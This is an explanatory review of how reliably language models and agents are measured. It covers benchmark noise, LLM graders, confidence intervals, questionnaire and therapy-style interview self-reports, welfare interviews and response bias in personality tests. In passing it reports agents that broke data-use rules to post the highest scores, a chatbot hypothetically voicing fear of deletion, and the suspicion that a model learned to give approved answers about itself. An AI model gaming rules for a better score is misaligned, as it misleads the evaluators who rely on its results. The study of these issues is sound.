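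### Benchmarks and agents

Chance alone can change a score by several percentage points. This is clearest with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each at two temperatures and with two scaffolds, on 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points between two runs may be noise. At the typical level of variation, detecting a real difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36.

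Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug. Temperature zero also lowered the share of tasks that one model, DeepSWE-preview, solved with the same scaffold, from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4%, so its score at zero is a poor guide to how it performs at the setting people use.

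With a different scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, those two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The model therefore has fairly lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, though on many others the outcome depends on luck. The 52.9% figure is more useful for judging whether the model can do a task at all, and the 15.5% figure for judging whether it can be relied on to do it.

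An agent's overall score can stay nearly constant across repeated runs even when its results on many individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave overall quality scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 planning and optimization tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three.

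Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a trend in consistency across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores the maximum of 1. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

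Some recent results are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran a model called Astra on 50 computer tasks, each with five different seeds. Astra fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six never. Its success rate was 87.2% with one attempt and 88.0% with five, so retrying hardly helped. This shows that instability isn't inevitable, but not that newer models are steadier in general, because the tasks differ from those in the other studies.

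Chance makes rare behavior harder to measure than an average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Scores typically varied more between identical runs of one pairing than average scores differed between pairings, and comparing two pairings on three runs each favored the weaker one 28 to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A tester who ran each pairing once would have had roughly an 82% chance of seeing no violations.

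### The grader as a source of error

Many tests use a second language model, called a grader or judge, to score the first one's answers, so the grader's variation becomes part of the result. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times at a temperature of 0.3. The intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for repeated ratings, was only 0.417. Averaging more ratings reduced the noise but didn't help the grader identify papers that deserved rejection, because its scores were in the wrong part of the scale.

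Small differences in wording can affect results more than chance does. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two reruns of a grader at temperature zero agreed with the original run on 96.7% and 93.3% of outcomes. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.95 and 0.91. Rewriting the grader's instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while keeping every definition, lowered it to 0.57, so the grader was evidently responding to the names as well as the definitions.

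A grader can also rank answers well and still score them all too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one coefficient for agreement on the order of responses and another for agreement on the scores themselves. Its four model graders consistently scored responses higher than human experts did. On a test with a fixed pass mark, that bias can change the verdict on every run.

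Some classical coefficients are misleading when testers apply them to graders. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts, which looks poor, but it was 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would have looked just as unreliable, because the coefficient depends on how the answers and checklist items vary, and there was only one grader. In simulations that held the grader's error rate constant, changing how much the answers varied moved the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.68.

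Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat a related coefficient below 0.7 as evidence that a model isn't fit to be a grader. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. This is a good objection, but Choi and colleagues also test the grader itself by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to its prompt. The most useful numbers in Zhu's experiment are two simpler error rates. The grader accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Anyone with a set of correct verdicts can calculate these rates.

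### Retrained copies

Only retrained copies of a model can show whether the same training process would produce the same tendency again, and there is little evidence about them. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and found substantial differences in the results. But all the copies shared the same pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage to repeat for a large model. A trait that appeared in all of them might still have arisen by chance during pretraining.

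Comparing models before and after a stage of training is a cheaper substitute. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 pairs of models from 11 organizations, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 62 pairs, the model described itself as warmer and more absorbed in experience after the training. This is good evidence that such training tends to produce warm self-descriptions, but it doesn't show how much two models trained with the same company's recipe would differ.

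### What can twenty runs establish?

If each run either shows a behavior or doesn't, a tester can estimate how often it occurs and put an interval around the estimate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that showed the behavior, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model misbehaves in 11 of 20 runs, p is 0.55 and the formula gives 0.542 ± 0.200. That is a range of about 34% to 74%, so the tester can't tell whether the model misbehaves more than half the time.

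| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 11 of 20 runs | 34% to 74% |
| 55 of 100 runs | 45% to 64% |
| 0 of 20 runs | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 100 runs | 0% to 3.7% |
| 10 of 312 runs | 1.8% to 5.8% |

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0% to 0% when a behavior never appears in the sample. That interval is too narrow, because a model that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without misbehaving.

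The Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent, so it doesn't apply to cached answers or to repeats at temperature zero that reproduce the same text. The unit being counted also has to match the conclusion. If three retrained copies all show a trait, the interval for how often the training recipe produces that trait runs from 44% to 100%, and running each copy another thousand times won't narrow it.

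Suppose a chatbot says it fears deletion in 550 of 1,000 independent runs of the same leading question. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 58%, which is a precise estimate of the rate for that model, prompt and settings. A lasting desire to avoid deletion, a role picked up from the question, or a habit of agreeing could each produce a rate of 55%. Another thousand runs would narrow the interval without making any of these explanations more likely.

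## Do questionnaires and interviews draw the same portrait of a model twice?

A language model's answers to a questionnaire usually average out to a recognizable profile, but individual answers often change when a tester reorders or rewords the questions. Interview results can change far more. In one set of therapy-style sessions, the same chatbots scored as anxious with a warm interviewer and as free of anxiety with a neutral one.

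### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Testers usually borrow questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The Big Five Inventory, for example, measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism with 44 short descriptions, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot". Respondents rate how well each description fits them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The tester reverses the ratings of descriptions that indicate a low level of a trait, so that a 2 for "Tends to be quiet" counts as a 4 for extraversion, and then averages the ratings for each trait. Questionnaires about values and politics work in much the same way, but use propositions instead of self-descriptions.

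With a model, the tester puts the instructions and the description in a prompt, and software extracts the number from the reply. Chatbots tend to explain their answers, so testers often tell them to reply with only a single digit. Testers can instead read the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer, which removes the noise from sampling.

The tester also has to decide whether to present the descriptions together or one at a time, and whether earlier answers stay in the conversation. If they stay, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question, so question order can affect the result even at temperature zero.

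### What moved the scores in PERSIST

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) describes PERSIST, a large test of these choices. The researchers gave 25 open models, with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They collected more than 2 million responses. The temperature was zero except in the experiments on reasoning, so most of the variation came from the researchers' changes to the test. Their main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to one question across runs. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in a tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

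The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders and kept everything else the same. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that some of the added stability may be an artifact, because larger models also gave more extreme and more flattering scores, and a score near the end of the scale can vary less.

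They also used a model to write 100 paraphrases of each question and checked them by hand. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering, while in the 19 smaller ones the difference wasn't significant. Larger models may pick up on small differences in meaning. A person might reasonably give different ratings to "Is reserved" and "Keeps to themselves", so some of this variation may not be error.

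Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation also made the smaller models much more variable and the four large ones more consistent.

Answers varied more from run to run in models that wrote out their reasoning first than in models that answered directly, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning. Yet reasoning also raised the probability that most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models gave to the answers they chose. The paper's explanation is that a model writes a different justification on each run, and each justification leads it confidently to a different number.

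Models gave steadier answers when told to answer as a Buddhist monk, and less steady ones when given a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. The researchers also rewrote items that seemed odd for a machine, turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects". This didn't reduce the variability, so human-centered wording is probably not the main cause.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. That goes well beyond the evidence, because PERSIST measured models' self-reports, not their behavior. A model could rate itself 3 on "Does a thorough job" in one run and 4 in the next, yet do equally thorough work every time.

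### Why another large study found the same kind of test reliable

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same Big Five Inventory. They tested each of four models on all 2,500 combinations of five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two orders of the answer options. They set the temperature to zero and put the items in random order.

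GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the five traits had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, so Huang and colleagues judged the model's answers satisfactorily reliable. They also repeated the test every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024 and found no significant change in its average scores, even though OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another during that period.

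The two studies report similar amounts of variation, but they measure it in different units and compare it with different things:

| | Tosato and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between runs | Usually one feature, such as question order | Five features in every combination, plus question order |
| What the spread describes | Answers to a single question | Trait scores, each an average of 8 to 10 answers |
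| Size of the spread | Above 0.3, even in the largest models | 0.3 to 0.4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Standard of comparison | A respondent who never changes an answer | Differences between people |
| Verdict | Persistent instability | Satisfactory reliability |

Huang and colleagues' spread is larger than it looks because each score is an average of nine answers. If nine answers each vary independently by 0.3, their average varies by only 0.1. A spread of 0.3 to 0.4 in the average means that single answers moved much further, or that many moved in the same direction. This isn't surprising, since Huang and colleagues changed more about the test and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

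The comparison with people is also too easy a test. The human figures describe how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's score changes on a second attempt. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would also pass, because its trait scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues have better evidence that the answers weren't random. GPT-3.5's profiles clustered toward one side of the space of possible scores, whereas random profiles would cluster in the middle. Only 77 of the 2,500 were outliers, and nearly all of those came from Arabic or Chinese prompts in which 1 meant "strongly agree", probably because the model misread the scale.

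With a spread of 0.3, reliability depends on how much models' true scores vary. It would be 0.84 if their standard deviation were 0.7, as it is for people, but only 0.10 if it were 0.1. The second case may be closer to the truth, because *Personality Without Persons?* found that differences between models accounted for just 3% of the total variance in Big Five scores. Its comparison of models before and after assistant training also suggests that this training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits.

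These results are fairly consistent with each other. Assistants share a broad profile of being agreeable, conscientious and not very neurotic, and it stays much the same under most changes to the test. The same questionnaire is much less reliable for telling assistants apart, and single answers are even less reliable.

### Political coordinates

Early research on models' opinions produced more alarming results. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, put 693 questions from 39 questionnaires to 17 models. Adding a space at the end of the prompt could flip an answer. According to the team's slides, most of the models were fairly consistent when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes", but very few were clearly more consistent than chance when the researchers negated the statement. A model might agree with both a statement and its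 negation. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2024) similarly found that the personality scores of ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models changed with the prompt template and the order of the options. Many of these models would now count as very weak, and larger models and those trained to follow instructions handled negation better.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that uses responses to 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", to place respondents on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. The test has no neutral option, so 10 of the 12 earlier papers that had given it to models pressed them to choose. Without that pressure, every model the researchers tried often failed to pick an option,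 and most of the GPT models never picked one. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers even when the prompt added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model doesn't take a side by default, the side it takes under pressure is weak evidence of its views.

Small changes in wording changed the results a lot. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of how it "perceives" a proposition, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), on axes that run from −10 to 10. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 map. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the other model tested, stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten wordings. A tester could therefore reliably report that these models leaned libertarian-left on this test,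 but not their exact coordinates.

The answer format mattered too. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any. Random instability would have produced switches in both directions, so the format shifted the answers toward disagreement.

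More recent work measures this sensitivity and averages over it. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They sampled 300 combinations of features such as instructions, answer labels and option order, across 14 languages, and read the answer probabilities directly. Most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average. Changing the language often moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the instructions and answer format also had clear effects. These shifts are large enough to make a close comparison between two models unreliable, but they are small relative to the test's full range.

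An average position can also be misleading. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, landed near the center of the map because its answers had no detectable political direction. Debevc and colleagues found that its most likely answers to the propositions pointed in the libertarian-left direction 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70% on both axes. Repeating the test on the smallest model would keep placing it near the center, even though its answers don't lean in any detectable direction.

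Debevc and colleagues also found that reasoning made results steadier, which seems to contradict PERSIST. They compared Qwen 3 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in 24 combinations of model and assigned political role. Thinking reduced the area over which the coordinates scattered in all 24, typically by about half. It also moved the average position 0.33 points to the left, so the tighter cluster was not simply a more precise estimate of the same position. But the models wrote a free-text answer in both modes before choosing an option, and the researchers combined the answers to all 62 propositions. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues looked at single questions that called for a bare number, and differences between single answers can cancel in a total.

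### Therapy sessions

An open interview gives a model more room to describe itself and the interviewer more room to influence the description. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients, promised to keep them "safe, supported and heard", and asked them standard questions about their early years, relationships and fears. None of the questions mentioned trauma, but the models described their training as if it had been a difficult childhood. Gemini compared its initial training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and called the people who corrected it strict parents. Claude declined to play the client and said it lacked feelings.

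The researchers then ran 525 controlled sessions to find out what the stories depended on. In one experiment, they changed the interviewer's manner and ended each session with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21. A score of 10 or more counts as moderate or severe anxiety in people. They also counted how often the answers contained emotional themes, such as shame, and technical ones, such as training and constraints:

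| Interviewer | Average anxiety score | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapist, who reframes each answer | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

Each row covers 25 sessions, although one session in the last row gave no scores. The models would seem reliably anxious to someone who repeated the test only with a warm interviewer, and reliably calm to someone who used only a neutral one. The models named the GAD-7 correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognizing the test can't explain the difference.

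The layout of a questionnaire had similarly large effects. In an earlier part of the study, ChatGPT's extended thinking mode scored 80, the maximum, on a worry questionnaire when the questions came one at a time, and 16, the minimum, when they all came in a single prompt.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that a stable "alignment conflict schema" underlies the answers. This is a recurring set of themes about training, evaluation, constraint and worth, expressed in emotional or technical language depending on the interviewer's manner. As evidence, they note that the themes didn't depend on a long conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new chat, the overall theme score was 96.4% of its level in continuous conversations. The themes also persisted after a message told the model that its account was wrong, and they appeared in a performance review with no therapist.

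This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper emphasizes that both kinds of session began with the same number of themes, but the two conditions were identical at that point, since the first question of a continuous conversation has no history either. The correction named the ideas it denied, such as punishment and training, and the paper acknowledges that this may have prompted the model to mention them again. A performance review also invites the model to talk about evaluation and limitations.

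Models do go through training and evaluation, and their developers do restrict them, so a model with no inner conflict could mention these facts whenever someone asked about its history or limits. The stable part of the portrait may therefore be little more than accurate general knowledge. The shame and fear, which would suggest conflict, depended heavily on the framing. When the researchers told models to describe themselves in the third person and without emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while constraints still came up in 99% of them.

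Even the effect of warmth was inconsistent. Warm interviews produced more of these themes than neutral ones in the experiment with the anxiety scale, but in another experiment warmth sharply reduced them in Gemini. A tester who varied only warmth, in a single setting, could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### Interviews about a model's welfare

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also interviews its models, asking about their welfare. Its system card for Claude 4, a public report on the model's testing, included findings from its own staff and from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems. According to NYU (2025), which hosted a discussion of the work, the two groups combined interviews with behavioral experiments and stressed that nobody should take the evidence at face value. *Model Evaluations & Welfare*, a handout that quotes the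 card, describes a model that readily used the language of experience, such as "I feel satisfied", but kept qualifying it.

Newer Claude models seem harder to lead. Eleos again contributed an assessment to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and found the model significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than Claude Opus 4, according to *Eleos AI Research*. In Anthropic's automated interviews, which *Section 5* summarizes, Mythos Preview was the most consistent of seven generations of models and the least affected by interviewers who tried to lead it. It rated its feelings about its circumstances as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases. In 83% of interviews, its answers included a warning that its training might make its self-reports unreliable. A later Anthropic system card describes Mythos 5.1's view of its circumstances as mildly positive.

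Resistance to leading questions rules out the simplest explanation for a welfare report, that the model is just agreeing with the interviewer, but the report may still be inaccurate. The blogger thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that the circumstances of a discussion deeply affect how models talk about their welfare, and that an interviewer may mistake one mask among many for the true model. thezvi also interprets the evidence on Claude Opus 4.7 as a sign that the model learned to give approved answers about itself. Training of that kind would produce the steadiness that scores well in the interviews. The model would have had this disposition before the interview, but it would be a disposition to answer welfare questions in a certain way.

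Other framings still have large effects. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes a 2025 study in which Cameron Berg and colleagues told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend only to their own processing. The prompt didn't mention consciousness or feeling, but the models began to describe present experience in the first person. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that when Anthropic gave that model a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents, the probability it offered in a discussion of its own moral status fell to between 15% and 35%. Thezvi calls this stacking the deck, but the drop could also be a sensible response to new information, just as a person might revise an opinion about their health after reading their medical file. A changed answer is a sign of suggestibility only if the interviewer has given the model no good reason to change it.

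### Do stated preferences match choices?

These interviews alone can't show whether a model acts on what it says. Khadangi and colleagues didn't test whether a model with a high anxiety score behaved anxiously. Their closest test was to interrupt the sessions with recipe requests and factual questions, and the models fully answered 85.9% of them. Some answers contained themes from the therapy, but the earlier conversation was still in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the themes would appear in ordinary work.

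*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers first asked models what they preferred, then let them move freely around a virtual environment and choose between alternatives. They later attached costs and rewards to the options to see whether the choices changed. A model can say "I prefer philosophy" without giving anything up, so forgoing a reward to reach a philosophical conversation is stronger evidence of that preference. Stated preferences and choices tended to agree, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose and other aspects of welfare, and the answers weren't consistent across prompts with the same meaning.

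So a model's stated preferences can match its choices even when its questionnaire answers are unstable. The match may not extend to other methods, since different question formats gave conflicting results in Hung's study. Preferences for particular tasks may be easier to check than general moods, because a tester can offer the model those tasks. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the strongest preference of any tested model for difficult, generative and beneficial tasks, while its scores in the automated welfare interviews were similar to Mythos Preview's.

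### A role or a character?

One interpretation is that the prompt creates the portrait, so a model answers as a troubled client when given a therapist's opening lines and as a survey respondent when given a survey. The anxiety scores fit this interpretation well, as does the ease with which models change their politics on request. In Debevc and colleagues' study, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic score of −2.73 with no assigned role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

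On the other reading, training gives a model a default character that appears under some conditions but not others. This would explain why assistants lean the same way politically under so many wordings, and why Claude turned down a role that three other chatbots accepted. It would also explain what happened when Debevc and colleagues asked models to play an authoritarian left-winger. The models' economic answers generally moved left, but in seven of the eight models the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction no more often than chance. In this role, the largest Gemma model still rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation. These answers may reflect a trained character, although training data with few authoritarian left-wingers could have had the same effect.

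Röttger and colleagues suggest that models have stable opinions on some topics and a wide range of possible opinions on others. This seems right, so testers should ask whether a model has a default separately for each trait. The evidence for a default is good for a broad libertarian-left lean on the Political Compass Test, but poor for anxiety.

Repeating the same interview can't show whether a model's account comes from its disposition or from the therapist's script. A better test would keep the script and change the identity assigned to the model. If a model gave the same account of shame and punishment when told that it was a fictional AI with a happy upbringing, the account would come from the script. Khadangi and colleagues list assigned identities among the controls that future experiments should use.

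A tester could also look for the trait in a setting that doesn't prompt it. If a model is really ashamed of its mistakes, it might check its work or apologize more often during an ordinary coding task, in a new conversation with no talk of feelings. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses a similar design for political opinions. Models answer five direct questions about a politician's social media post and also write a reply or a comment. The stance should be the same in both if it comes from the model's default character, but it may differ if the survey questions led the model to play a survey respondent.

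To find out whether assistant training produced a model's character, researchers can compare the model before and after that training, and then check retrained copies. They should use several neutral framings, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not answer interview questions at all, and would then look as if it had no character.

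## Can a result be repeatable and still be made by the test?

A model that tends to answer 4 out of 5 regardless of the statement will look rather anxious on a questionnaire whose statements describe anxiety and rather calm on one whose statements describe calm, and both results will recur on every rerun. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) looked for this response bias in 56 models and concluded that it accounts for most of the differences between models on standard personality tests.

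### Reverse-keyed items

Psychologists detect response bias by including items that describe opposite ends of a trait. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", counts toward neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", counts against it, so on a scale from 1 to 5, testers subtract the rating from 6. A person who really worries will rate the first kind of item high and the second low, but someone who just likes high numbers will rate both high.

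The same idea works for choices. To find out whether a model likes risk, a tester can offer pairs of lotteries and label the riskier one "B" in some pairs and "A" in others. A model that likes risk will switch letters to follow the risky lottery, and a model that likes the letter B will not. (Audits of hiring decisions have a similar problem with the order of the candidates.)

A scoring mistake can also produce a result that is repeatable but false. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of how well models imitate survey respondents. The dataset stored the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items in reversed form, but the audit compared them with model answers that had not been reversed. Running the models again would have reproduced the error. After the correction, the best model was MiniMax M3 instead of GPT-5.4 mini.

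### How to separate the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that each answer has the form:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The respondent's trait is θ, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive if the respondent leans toward high numbers and negative if toward low ones. The last term, ε, is noise that averages out over many items.

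Let F be a respondent's average rating of the forward-keyed items and R their average rating of the reverse-keyed items, before any reversing. Apart from noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Solving these two equations gives:

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on the forward-keyed items, which looks fairly neurotic, and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, which looks fairly calm. Since F and R are both 4, its estimated trait is 3 + 0 = 3 and its estimated bias is 4 − 3 = 1. Its answers contain no information about neuroticism, so the trait estimate of 3 doesn't mean that the model is moderately neurotic. A model that answered 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones would have an estimated trait of 4 and an estimated bias of 0.

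A similar calculation shows whether the members of a group differ mainly in trait or in bias. The covariance of F and R is positive if respondents with a high F also tend to have a high R, and negative if they tend to have a low one. Since 2m is the same for everyone, it has no effect, and:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

Multiplying out the brackets also produces the covariance of θ and b, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The covariance of F and R is therefore positive when bias varies more than the trait and negative when the trait varies more.

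If trait and bias are unrelated and there are enough items to make noise negligible, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by this gives their correlation:

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + ρ = 2Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)). The share of the variance that comes from bias is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. It is 0 when ρ is −1, one half when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is +1.

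### Models differ mostly in bias, and people mostly in traits

The researchers gave the models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a new conversation, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The correlations between F and R had opposite signs in the two groups:

| Trait | 56 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
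| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, among models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% among models and from 9% to 16% among people.

Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, and the bias share is still above three quarters. Models sometimes misread negation, and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", but leaving those items out changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

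Bias was less of a problem in the strongest models. Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were about as biased as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Their F and R still correlated positively, but ten models are too few to estimate the bias share well.

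Like a reliability coefficient, the bias share describes differences between models, so it would be 100% if all 56 were equally agreeable. Shared agreeableness doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale. This result is hard to reconcile with the agreeable, conscientious profile that other studies have found in chatbots, perhaps partly because many of the 56 models are small.

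### High reliability from one-sided tests

Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including questionnaires and lottery choices, which 1,507 people had already taken. That made 29 instruments, some with only forward-keyed items and others with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. The proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with an instrument's internal consistency at −0.95 among models and −0.41 among people.

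On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most textbooks would call good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. The pattern held in all ten variations of the procedure, which included changes such as reordering the answer options and varying whether the model could see its earlier answers.

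For example, suppose single ratings have a variance of 10, with 1 from the trait, 4 from bias and 5 from noise. Two forward-keyed items share both trait and bias, so they correlate at (1 + 4)/10, or 0.5. After the tester reverses the reverse-keyed scores, a forward-keyed item and a reverse-keyed item share the trait, but bias pushes them in opposite directions, so they correlate at (1 − 4)/10, or −0.3. A test with ten forward-keyed items has an alpha of 0.91. A test with five of each has an average correlation of 0.056 and an alpha of 0.37, even though the models and their bias are the same.

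The balanced test is better, even though its alpha is lower. Averaging five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items cancels the bias and leaves a trait variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, so the reliability of the average is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Alpha is lower because it counts the bias as disagreement between the items. The collapse of alpha on balanced tests is therefore weaker evidence against traits in models than the bias shares are.

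A tester can also manufacture a profile by choosing which items to include. Scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differ by twice the bias, so a model with a trait of 3 and a bias of 0.5 scores 3.5 on an impulsiveness test with only forward-keyed items and 2.5 on one with only reverse-keyed items. Either test would give a repeatable result, and a company could choose the one that suited it. The shifts were larger for risk than for personality, and larger for open-weight models than for proprietary ones. Some of this shift may not be bias. In one of the lottery tasks, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed problems also differed in whether the respondent stood to gain or lose money, so a real difference in attitude to gains and losses could produce the same shift.

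### Why reruns don't expose the bias

The study did not measure test-retest reliability. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and looked at consistency between items. But they found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially across instruments of the same type, so an identical rerun would reproduce it. In the invented example, a repeat of the ten forward-keyed items with fresh noise would correlate with the original at 5/5.5, or 0.91, but four fifths of the variance that recurred would be bias.

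Rerunning a test with reworded items isn't much better if the items keep the same direction. A model that favors high numbers will agree with "I worry about things" and also with "I often feel worried". PERSIST measured how much answers changed across 100 paraphrases of each question, so a bias that stayed the same across all of them would have counted as stability.

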